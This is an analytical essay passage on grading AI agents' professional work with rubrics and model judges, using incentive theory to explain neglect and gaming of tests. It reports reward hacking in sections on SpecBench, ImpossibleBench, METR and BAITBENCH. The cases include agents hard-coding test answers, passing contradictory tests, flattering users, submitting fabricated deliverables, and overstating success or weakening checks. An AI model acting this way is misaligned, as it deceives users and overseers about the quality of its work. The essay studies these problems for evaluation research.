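Two benchmarks that OpenAI published in 2025 used this method on a large scale. PaperBench asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors, contained 8,316 separate requirements. For HealthBench, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, including some that deducted points for things a reply should not contain. Many of the criteria were specific, such as whether a reply tells the patient to seek emergency care, and model judges did fairly well on them. The HealthBench judge agreed with physicians about as much as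 physicians agreed with one another.

Professional reports are harder to break down into criteria. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 7,000 response-criterion pairs in fields such as physics, finance and consulting, each marked by a human expert. Researchers can compare a judge's marks with the experts' one at a time. This is a good test of whether the judge applies a criterion correctly, but it doesn't test whether the criteria cover what matters.

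### A memo that meets every criterion

Suppose a company with four garden centres asks two AI agents whether it should start offering home delivery, and gives them its accounts and leases. Each agent submits a memo. A consultant has written a ten-point rubric for grading the memos.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimates first-year costs from the accounts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
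| Compares the company's own vans with a courier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions that two of the leases end next year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists at least five risks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fits on two pages | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **7** |

Memo A recommends buying vans and delivering from all four shops in the spring. It lists nine risks. The seventh, between parking fines and bad weather, is that the leases on two shops end next year, and those two shops would handle most of the deliveries. Memo B opens with the leases and recommends using a courier until the company knows whether it can renew them. It names only two risks and runs onto a third page.

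Most consultants would much prefer Memo B, because an owner who follows Memo A may buy vans for shops that are about to close. But nothing in Memo A is false, and a judge that gave it full marks would have applied every criterion correctly.

Memo A gives the fact that should decide the question no more weight than the eight other items it lists, and its recommendation ignores that fact. The rubric misses this because it awards points for the leases and the recommendation separately. The score is a sum, so it can't reflect how one part of the memo bears on another unless a criterion specifically covers that.

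The consultant could fix the ranking by adding a criterion that the recommendation must depend on the leases, and this would be worth the effort if many agents were going to attempt the same task. But the decisive fact will be different for the next client, and finding it means doing much of the consulting before writing the rubric. A criterion such as "gives each risk the weight it deserves" would suit any client, but it is a standard in Scott and Triantis's sense, so the judge would have to make the judgement that the rubric was supposed to break into easier pieces.

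In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested AI agents on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from graphic design to planning research. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or asked for revisions, if a human had submitted it.

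They suspect that the points came disproportionately from the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few tokens (units of text), so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent had nominally run an experiment and reported a result. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Like Memo A, Fable's chart included too much and didn't show what mattered most.

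Changing how points are combined can solve a narrower problem, which is that a weighted sum lets an agent offset an invented source by doing well elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that prevents this by giving any submission with a material factual error a zero on its main measure, the pass rate. FrontierCode's blockers serve the same purpose for code. But Memo A contains no error, so it would still pass.

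### How closely judges agree with experts

To replace a court, a model judge has to agree with competent humans and reach the same verdict when asked again. A worker shouldn't be able to get a favorable verdict without doing the work, and the losing side should get reasons it can contest. Most published measurements are of agreement with humans.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is especially useful because it also measured how often the experts agreed with each other. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and had experts write 30 tasks for each. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more deliverables without being told who or what had produced them, and justified their choices in detail. Each comparison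 took more than an hour on average.

OpenAI also trained an experimental model judge to make these comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

The gap of five percentage points, which many people cite as small, looks larger when agreement is measured against chance. Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time if neither ever declared a tie. The experts' agreement is 21 points above that level and the judge's is 16, about three-quarters as much.

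With some further assumptions, the inequality from contract theory shows what this means for incentives. Suppose one of the two deliverables really is better, each expert spots it with probability *p*, and different graders make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. The judge's own accuracy *q* follows from its agreement with the experts:

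*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.66,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.75. Now suppose a worker earns a bonus *b* for beating a rival deliverable, and that only careful work, at an extra cost *c*, really beats it. With an expert deciding, *h* − *l* is 0.82 − 0.18, or about 0.65 before rounding, and the bonus must be a little over one and a half times *c*. With the judge deciding, *h* − *l* is about 0.5 and the bonus must be twice *c*. On these figures the judge is a weaker enforcer than an expert, though a usable one, and it costs far less than an hour of an expert's time.

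The doubtful assumption is that mistakes are independent. Two experts who disagree may have different blind spots, so an agent that exploits one expert's blind spots may gain nothing when the other grades its work. A model judge has the same blind spots every time. This matters little if the judge grades a fixed set of deliverables once, but much more if agents learn from its verdicts or the work changes.

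### A judge meets better work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as jewellery design, animation and architecture. Human evaluators decide whether each deliverable is at least as good as one a paid professional made. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt by the benchmark's makers in 2026 to replace these evaluators with a model judge. The judge, an agent built on a leading model, opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

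The researchers first adjusted the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. They then applied the adjusted judge to two newer models.

| Models | Humans accepted | Judge accepted | False passes among the judge's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 65% |
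| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the humans accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every deliverable the humans did, about two-thirds of those it accepted would be ones the humans had rejected.

A grader can give an agent a fair incentive to do good work and still be a poor acceptance check. Humans rejected nearly 94 percent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the judge accepted at least 12 percent of those, so *l* was at least 0.12. If *l* was no higher than that, the agent would still have plenty of reason to do good work, provided the judge reliably recognised it. But acceptable work was so rare that even this error rate meant most of the work the judge accepted was bad. A user who relied on the judge would have to check everything it accepted.

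The judge was better at ranking. It ordered the models much as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order) and correctly placed the two newer models above the rest. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for following relative progress but can't replace people in deciding how good the work is. That limitation matters little to a developer choosing between two models, but it matters when a payment depends on whether a particular deliverable is good enough, because the judge failed at that decision.

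One of the architecture projects asked for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would make from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was an untextured, malformed block. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this. Today's agents are still weak at operating professional software, so a judge built on one is likely to miss the fake for much the same reason that the agent produced it. Scott and Triantis worried about parties who fabricate evidence, as the agent did here by submitting an image of a design that did not exist.

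The researchers had a second agent, a critic, review each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. They found that this improved the results. But because a model had already vetted many of the deliverables before the model judge saw them, the remaining faults may have been more likely to be ones that models, including the judge, overlook. This is a guess, since the update doesn't compare the judge's errors with and without the critic.

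### Repeating the verdict

A language model may grade the same work differently the second time, whereas a test suite should return the same result for the same code. The model generates its answer partly at random, and details of presentation can sway it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Its verdict was consistent in only 65 percent of cases, and in most of the others it favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 is very old and the pairs were close, so the figure is weak evidence about current judges. Many evaluators now routinely run each comparison in both orders.

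Running a judge several times can inexpensively reduce the random part of its error. If a judge is wrong a quarter of the time and its mistakes are independent across runs, the majority of five runs will be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But if the judge is wrong because it never opens the 3D file, or because it scores long lists of risks too highly, all five runs will give the same wrong answer. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, since a judge that accepted everything would also be perfectly consistent.

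### Judges that prefer AI-written work

Model judges often grade work by the same model or a closely related one. Researchers have found that judges tend to favour such work, and call this *self-preference*. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can even make it worse.

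Using another company's model as the judge may not be a sufficient precaution. Andrew Maynard, an academic with nearly 40 years' experience, had Claude Fable 5 write a paper extending Maynard's own research. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, Maynard describes finding the ideas impressive but the prose a chore to read, and editing the paper line by line. Fable judged the edited version worse than the original, as did almost every other AI model Maynard asked.

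This is only one paper, and Maynard is not a neutral judge of their own editing. Still, if models prefer the same kind of prose, perhaps because they share training data, a panel of judges from several companies may offer much less protection than its size suggests. Tech Times also mentions *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours the output of related models, such as those trained on text it generated.

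For unverifiable quality, this kind of bias is worse than random error. A reader can observe that the prose is tiresome, but a worker who cared only about the judge's verdict would have left it that way, because in this case fixing it lowered the score.

### Reasons the losing side can check

A rubric has a clear advantage over a single overall mark because it shows why the work lost points. If the garden-centre memo loses a point for length, the provider can count the pages. If it loses points for omitting the cost estimate, the provider can point to the paragraph that contains the estimate, and a second judge or a human can quickly check.

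This works much less well for broad criteria. A judge that marks a memo down for failing to give each risk its due weight will supply a fluent explanation, but it may not reflect what led to the mark, and the provider can easily get another model to write an equally fluent reply. The persuasive reasons in the cases above instead point to something in the work that anyone can check, such as the malformed 3D model or the 22 percent of runs without an answer. Finding those facts was the hard part of the grading.

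The user who receives Memo A is in an even worse position. Every mark is correct, so they have no grading error to appeal, and their complaint is about the rubric itself.

### Epoch AI grades six models by hand

In November 2026, Epoch AI again tested AI models on its own work, this time with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But when Epoch's staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

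Other benchmarks of professional work reverse the order. OpenAI's results for Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step assignments, put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a partial-credit measure, according to IBTimes UK. On the legal benchmark, OpenAI reports that Astra passed at more than twice Fable's rate. The tasks differ, so the rankings don't contradict each other. Epoch's October set is also small enough that a few tasks could account for much of the 17 points. But a firm that chose between the two models by standard benchmark scores would have had no warning of the difference Epoch's staff saw.

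Most of the weaknesses Hong describes involve judgement. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking an agent to check its own deliverable against a human example would not have exposed the problem. On one kind of task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor.

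These results look strange beside those from GDPval. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on that benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor with longer projects. The results differ partly because GDPval gives models the request and the relevant files together, whereas Epoch's models had to find much of the context themselves, as an employee would. The standards also differ. GDPval experts choose which of two deliverables they prefer, and they can prefer one memo without wanting to send either to a client, while Epoch judges whether it would use the work as it stands.

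### Training on rubric scores

Besides using model judges to grade finished work, developers use the judges' rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This lets them train models on tasks that have no tests.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on questions in medicine and science. On HealthBench, it scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Breaking the judgement into criteria seems to have made the training signal more useful. The gain is real, but HealthBench also uses a rubric and a model judge, so the test would share some of the training's blind spots.

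A model in training can also learn what raises its score from the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their models learned to open with a compliment to the user or to praise their own answers. The researchers added a rubric to penalise these habits. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a cruder case in which the judge only had to compare the model's answer with a correct one. During one training run, the model stopped solving problems and wrote little more than the opening phrase of a solution, because the judge kept marking such phrases as correct. Some judges could even mark a single colon as correct. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on examples of these empty answers, and it almost never accepted them.

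Both repairs worked because a person reading the output could immediately spot the compliments or empty answers and describe the problem in a sentence. Memo A's fault is harder to put into a rule. A model that learned to list nine risks because long lists score well would look diligent to anyone who didn't read closely. The developer would have to notice the habit before writing a criterion against it, and would have no reason to look for it while the judge's scores were rising.

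### Will judges catch up with open-ended work?

Some people expect model judges to turn most expert judgement into a signal that developers can use, partly because experts could supply that judgement with less work. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that software engineers save a copy of a project and a rough specification before they start a job. When they finish, a model turns the record into a task for agents, with conditions for a model judge to apply. Because the engineer has just done the job, they can check those conditions, or grade an agent's attempt, with far less work than an outsider new to the project. This would also help with the garden-centre memo, since a consultant who had just advised the company would know about the leases.

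The models are also improving quickly at work that is hard to score. In its November 2026 report, METR found progress both on this kind of work and on tasks with checkable answers. When answers can be checked, the best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart from Epoch's October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

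Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, while people may disagree about whether a piece of real work was done well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this preference for easily verified tasks makes AI look more capable than it is. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

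METR's finding suggests that AI agents are getting better at open-ended work. So does the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators accepted 15.8 percent of Claude Fable 5's deliverables, almost twice the share for Opus 4.8. But the index also gives reason to doubt that automated graders can tell good open-ended work from bad, because its automated judge became less accurate as the work improved. Better agents could therefore leave users with more good deliverables but less reliable automated assessments of them.

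That result comes from one judge and two new models, and a judge built on a stronger model might do better. The fair test is to calibrate a judge on older work and then try it on deliverables from models it has never seen, as the Center for AI Safety did. Most published figures measure agreement on work similar to what the judge was tuned on, so they can't show whether a stronger judge would grade new models' work more accurately.

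## What happens to quality that no grader rewards

The tests on the tennis club's export gave the agent no reason to write either clear or convoluted code, but the code may still come out less clear than it would have with no tests at all. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when two tasks compete for the same effort, rewarding one gives the agent a reason to put less effort into the other.

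Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication so they can drill the basic skills on the exam. The opponents argue that a fixed salary would be better. Economic models with a single task couldn't represent the opponents' worry, because effort in those models can only go up or down, so Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the teacher two tasks.

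### How a reward for one task reduces effort on another

Let *t*₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and *t*₂ the effort on higher-order thinking. The school gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) from this effort, and the teacher bears a burden of *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in time and trouble. The school can measure only basic skills, with random error of variance *σ*². It pays a salary plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured performance.

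The teacher increases each effort until a little more would cost as much as it pays:

*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of a little more of each effort. The second equation says that the teacher does some unpaid work on higher-order thinking and stops when more would become a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The argument depends on this, since otherwise there would be no unpaid effort for the bonus to displace.

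Now the school raises the bonus, and the teacher spends more time on basic skills. Suppose that more effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring (*C*₁₂ > 0). The teacher was only just willing to spend the last hour on higher-order thinking, so once that hour becomes more tiring, the teacher cuts back. Each extra unit of *t*₁ reduces *t*₂ by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units, where *C*₂₂ is the rate at which *C*₂ rises with *t*₂.

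An extra unit of measured effort is therefore worth *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to the school, and it costs the teacher *C*₁, which equals *α*. If the measure were exact, the best bonus would make these two equal. With an inexact measure, a larger bonus also exposes the teacher to more luck. If *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk, the best bonus is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

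The numerator is the value of the measured effort minus the value of what it displaces. A noisy measure or a risk-averse teacher increases the denominator, which reduces the bonus further.

Suppose an extra hour of drilling basic skills and an extra hour of higher-order teaching are each worth 10 to the school, and the exam measures basic skills perfectly. If an hour of drilling displaces no higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 10. If it displaces 36 minutes, the best bonus is 4, and if it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. A more accurate exam wouldn't help in that last case, because it still wouldn't measure higher-order teaching.

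Effort on one task can also make the other easier. If preparing a lesson on fractions makes it easier to teach reasoning, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus for basic skills than those skills alone would justify. Similarly, whether rewarding an agent for passing tests harms the clarity of its code depends on whether clear code and correct code compete for effort, which we can't determine from the theory.

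Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which a fixed wage is best. A homeowner can easily tell whether a renovation finished on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the contractor can move hours freely between speed and care, will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and produces nothing of value without some care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws every hour away from care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality although delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and their buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

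### The same argument with an AI agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. A deliverable has *N* qualities, *q*₁ to *q*_N, and is worth *w*₁*q*₁ + … + *w*_N*q*_N to the user. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among them, and each quality rises with effort but at a diminishing rate. The evaluation covers only *K* of the *N* qualities. The agent then behaves as if each quality had an *effective weight*:

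- *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if it doesn't.

Here *r*ᵢ is the weight that the reward puts on quality *i*, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than what the user values, drives the agent's behaviour. The term (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ corresponds to the teacher's unpaid effort. Wang and Huang claim only that an agent's behaviour fits the formula, not that the agent consciously weighs anything.

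They define a *distortion index* as the effective weight divided by the true weight *w*ᵢ. Distortion here means a difference between the effort that raises a measured score and the effort that raises real value. Every ungraded quality has an index of 1 − *λ*, the lowest possible. They prove that ungraded qualities never receive more effort than the user would want and usually receive less, and that the user loses some value as a result.

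Take the export feature, and suppose that correctness and clarity are equally valuable to the user, so both true weights are 1. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has one unit of effort in all. The tests cover only correctness, with a reward weight of 1, and *λ* is 0.8. The effective weight of correctness is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and that of clarity is 0.2. The agent therefore behaves as if it were maximising √*e*₁ + 0.2√*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the efforts. At the maximum, a little more effort brings the same gain on either quality, so

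1/√*e*₁ = 0.2/√*e*₂, which gives *e*₂ = 0.04*e*₁.

| | Best split for the user | Split under the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on correctness | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Effort on clarity | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Total value | 1.41 | 1.18 |

The user loses about 17 percent of the value, and the test results are better than they would be under the split the user prefers.

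Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate the index before releasing a system, by probing a reward model to find *r*ᵢ and asking users or experts for *w*ᵢ. The index can rank qualities of equal value, but a developer can't tell from one quality's index alone whether that quality gets too much or too little effort. Wang and Huang state that a graded quality gets too little whenever its index is below 1. But if the reward weight in the example falls to 0.5, correctness has an index of 0.6 and still gets 0.9 of the effort, far more than the 0.5 the user would choose, because the only other quality has an index of 0.2.

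### Does the loss grow as graders cover less?

Their most ambitious claim is that the problem worsens without limit as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent uses it properly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the next, and ten tools form 45 pairs. The share of qualities that evaluation covers will approach zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

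That much follows from their assumptions. They then conclude that distortion must grow too, and cite their earlier proof. But the proof shows only that some loss exists when the evaluation covers some qualities and omits others, not how the loss changes with coverage.

The loss can shrink, as an extension of the worked example shows. The table keeps the square-root formula, equal values, a *λ* of 0.8 and a reward weight of 1 on every graded quality.

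| Qualities graded | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| All | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 6 | 25% |
| 1 in 25 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| None | 0% |

When the evaluation covers one quality in a hundred, the agent puts 25 times as much effort into that quality as into any other. That is still only a fifth of its total effort, and it spreads the rest evenly over the others. When the evaluation covers none, the agent has no incentive to shift effort away from what the user values, like the contractor on a fixed price.

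The pattern depends on the reward weight staying at 1. If the one graded quality in a hundred had a reward weight of 100, the user would lose about 88 percent. So the claim could be true of real agents, but it needs an assumption that the proof doesn't include, about how strongly developers reward the few things they can measure.

Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score could not cover everything, because one number carries only one dimension of feedback. This seems mistaken. If a score equalled the deliverable's total value, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the user wanted. What matters is which qualities affect the score, and a single number can depend on all of them.

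For unverifiable quality, the model's main weakness is that it counts human ratings as evaluation. The user of the export can see that the code is convoluted but can't see that the agent guessed the time zone. If only tests determine the reward, the model classes both clarity and the guess as ungraded. If the reward includes the user's rating, only the guess is ungraded. Both classifications are correct, but the model can't represent the fact that asking the user would help with the convoluted code and not with the guess.

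### Ungraded quality can improve anyway

Qualities that no grader rewards can still improve during training, because training makes the model more capable. If the model only had a fixed budget of effort to divide, every gain on a graded quality would mean a loss elsewhere. METR's maintainers saw code quality improve from one Claude model to the next, although the benchmark's tests didn't measure it. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not faster code. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a graded quality can benefit a related ungraded one, but say that this reduces the loss to the ungraded quality without eliminating it.

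However, an improvement between models doesn't show that the distortion has gone. Suppose the agent's budget in the worked example grows from 1 unit to 13. The agent still spends 96 percent on correctness, but clarity rises from 0.20 to 0.71, the level that an even split of the original unit would have achieved. The user is much better off but could do better still with a different grader. Detecting the distortion would require holding the model fixed and changing what the grader rewards.

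Such comparisons are uncommon. *Beyond Passing Tests* reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, and only 70 measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve. The paper also tested a loop that some developers use, in which a model writes code, a static analyser checks it for suspicious patterns without running it, and the model fixes whatever is flagged. Compared with generating several versions and keeping the best, the loop did better only on the analyser's own fault counts, and a model judge rated the loop's code lower for every model. Model judges have their own biases, but the result is what we would expect from the multitask argument if fixing flagged patterns competes with writing readable code.

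### Neglect and gaming

An agent that neglects clarity still produces the correctness that the tests check, so the tennis club's export works and their verdict on correctness is true. An agent that *games* the tests makes them pass without producing correct work. In the inequality *b*(*h* − *l*) > *c*, gaming raises *l*, the chance that bad work earns the bonus, even for correctness, which the bonus was meant to secure.

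Wang and Huang make a similar distinction. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort towards what a fixed evaluation covers. In the Campbell regime, it also works to make its output harder to evaluate. They conjecture, without a full proof, that agents move from the first regime to the second once they become capable enough. They argue that developers can reduce neglect by adding checks, but that this may be self-defeating against an agent that can undermine checks faster than people can add them.

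It is hard to tell from scores alone whether an agent's work meets the specification or only passes the tests the agent can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because each command worked alone but couldn't pass information to the others.

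Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", which is too strong a name for much of what they found. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that failed to work together were far more common. The gap was also larger for weaker models, some of which may have been unable to do better.

In the clearest exploit, the agent wrote a "compiler" that stored answers to the visible tests instead of translating C programs into machine instructions. It scored 97 percent on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

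Zhao and colleagues also let the agents see tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet a larger set of conflicting demands. It hardly changed on several other tasks. The added tests helped when the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to do it.

### How often agents game tests

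Researchers can measure gaming separately from inability by setting tasks that an agent can't pass while following the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had put the tests ahead of the instructions.

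GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench tasks with one altered test result. An agent might conceivably have taken the altered test as a correction to the instructions. But GPT-5 still passed 54 percent of the time in a second version, where that explanation doesn't work because two tests required opposite results and no ordinary program could satisfy both. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9 percent of the time. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but newer models still show the same behaviour.

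METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. When it counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR considered neither number a reliable measure of the model's ability. A firm paying for each passing result without checking for cheating would have paid on the basis of the larger estimate.

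The rates in such experiments depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) left shortcuts available in tasks that agents could also do honestly, and found rates from zero to 13.9 percent across 13 models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges found gaming in 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents. Neither figure measures how often an agent games the tests in a typical job. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the research organisation Transluce reviewed real coding sessions and found severe cases of an agent overstating its success or weakening the checks on its work in nearly 2 percent of them. That category is broader than gaming tests.

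METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that gamed their graders showed that they knew the user didn't want this, and disavowed it when asked. Agents in *BAITBENCH* often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Most neglect differs from gaming in this respect, because the agent may have had no sign that the user cared about the ungraded quality.

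Instructions sometimes greatly reduce cheating. On the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent by replacing a loose prompt with the strict one. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt alone left the rate at 54 percent, and letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human cut that to 9 percent. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods reduced gaming by only 6.2 percentage points, and Rogero reproduces a table from METR in which asking a model not to cheat left its rate at 80 percent. The results plausibly differ because the successful instructions gave the agent another acceptable way to finish, whereas "do not cheat" leaves it with only a failing test to submit.

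Training on rewards may encourage gaming. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one later trained mainly to imitate example answers exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 13.9 percent for the one trained by reinforcement learning. All of their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Weaker rewards on the measured part

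Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for measurable work when it competes with valuable work that can't be measured. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer could do this by having one agent write code that passes the tests and another, which gets no reward for passing them, tidy it up.

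In Wang and Huang's terms, a weaker reward means a lower *λ*. If *λ* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the worked example, the agent spends 74% of its effort on correctness and 26% on clarity, and total value rises from 1.18 to 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.41.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small chatbot with a learned reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. In ordinary training, the reward kept climbing while the answers got worse. After one pass through the data, another language model rated the trained model's answers better than the starting model's only 0.1 percent of the time, after adjusting for length. The researchers then tried a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour and, separately, a ceiling on the reward. Each change lowered the trained model's reward but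 raised the share of comparisons it won. With their preferred method, in which the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off, it won 70.8 percent of comparisons.

The form of the limit mattered. Clipping the reward to a band around its running average failed completely, perhaps because the band rose with the scores. The experiment is also more direct evidence about gaming than about neglect. Its reward model was meant to measure the quality of the whole answer and became misleading at high scores, whereas a test suite doesn't measure clarity at any score. The penalty for departing from the starting model is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's case, since it preserves whatever good habits the model had before any reward, much as a small bonus preserves the teacher's unpaid effort.

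Developers of coding agents have mostly done the opposite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends that they use test results as the main reward for fixing reported problems whenever tests exist, and use other signals only as a supplement. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, kept the test reward and added a monitor. The monitor, described in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), examined each step the agent took during training and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. As training went on, an AI reviewer searched samples of the agent's work for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

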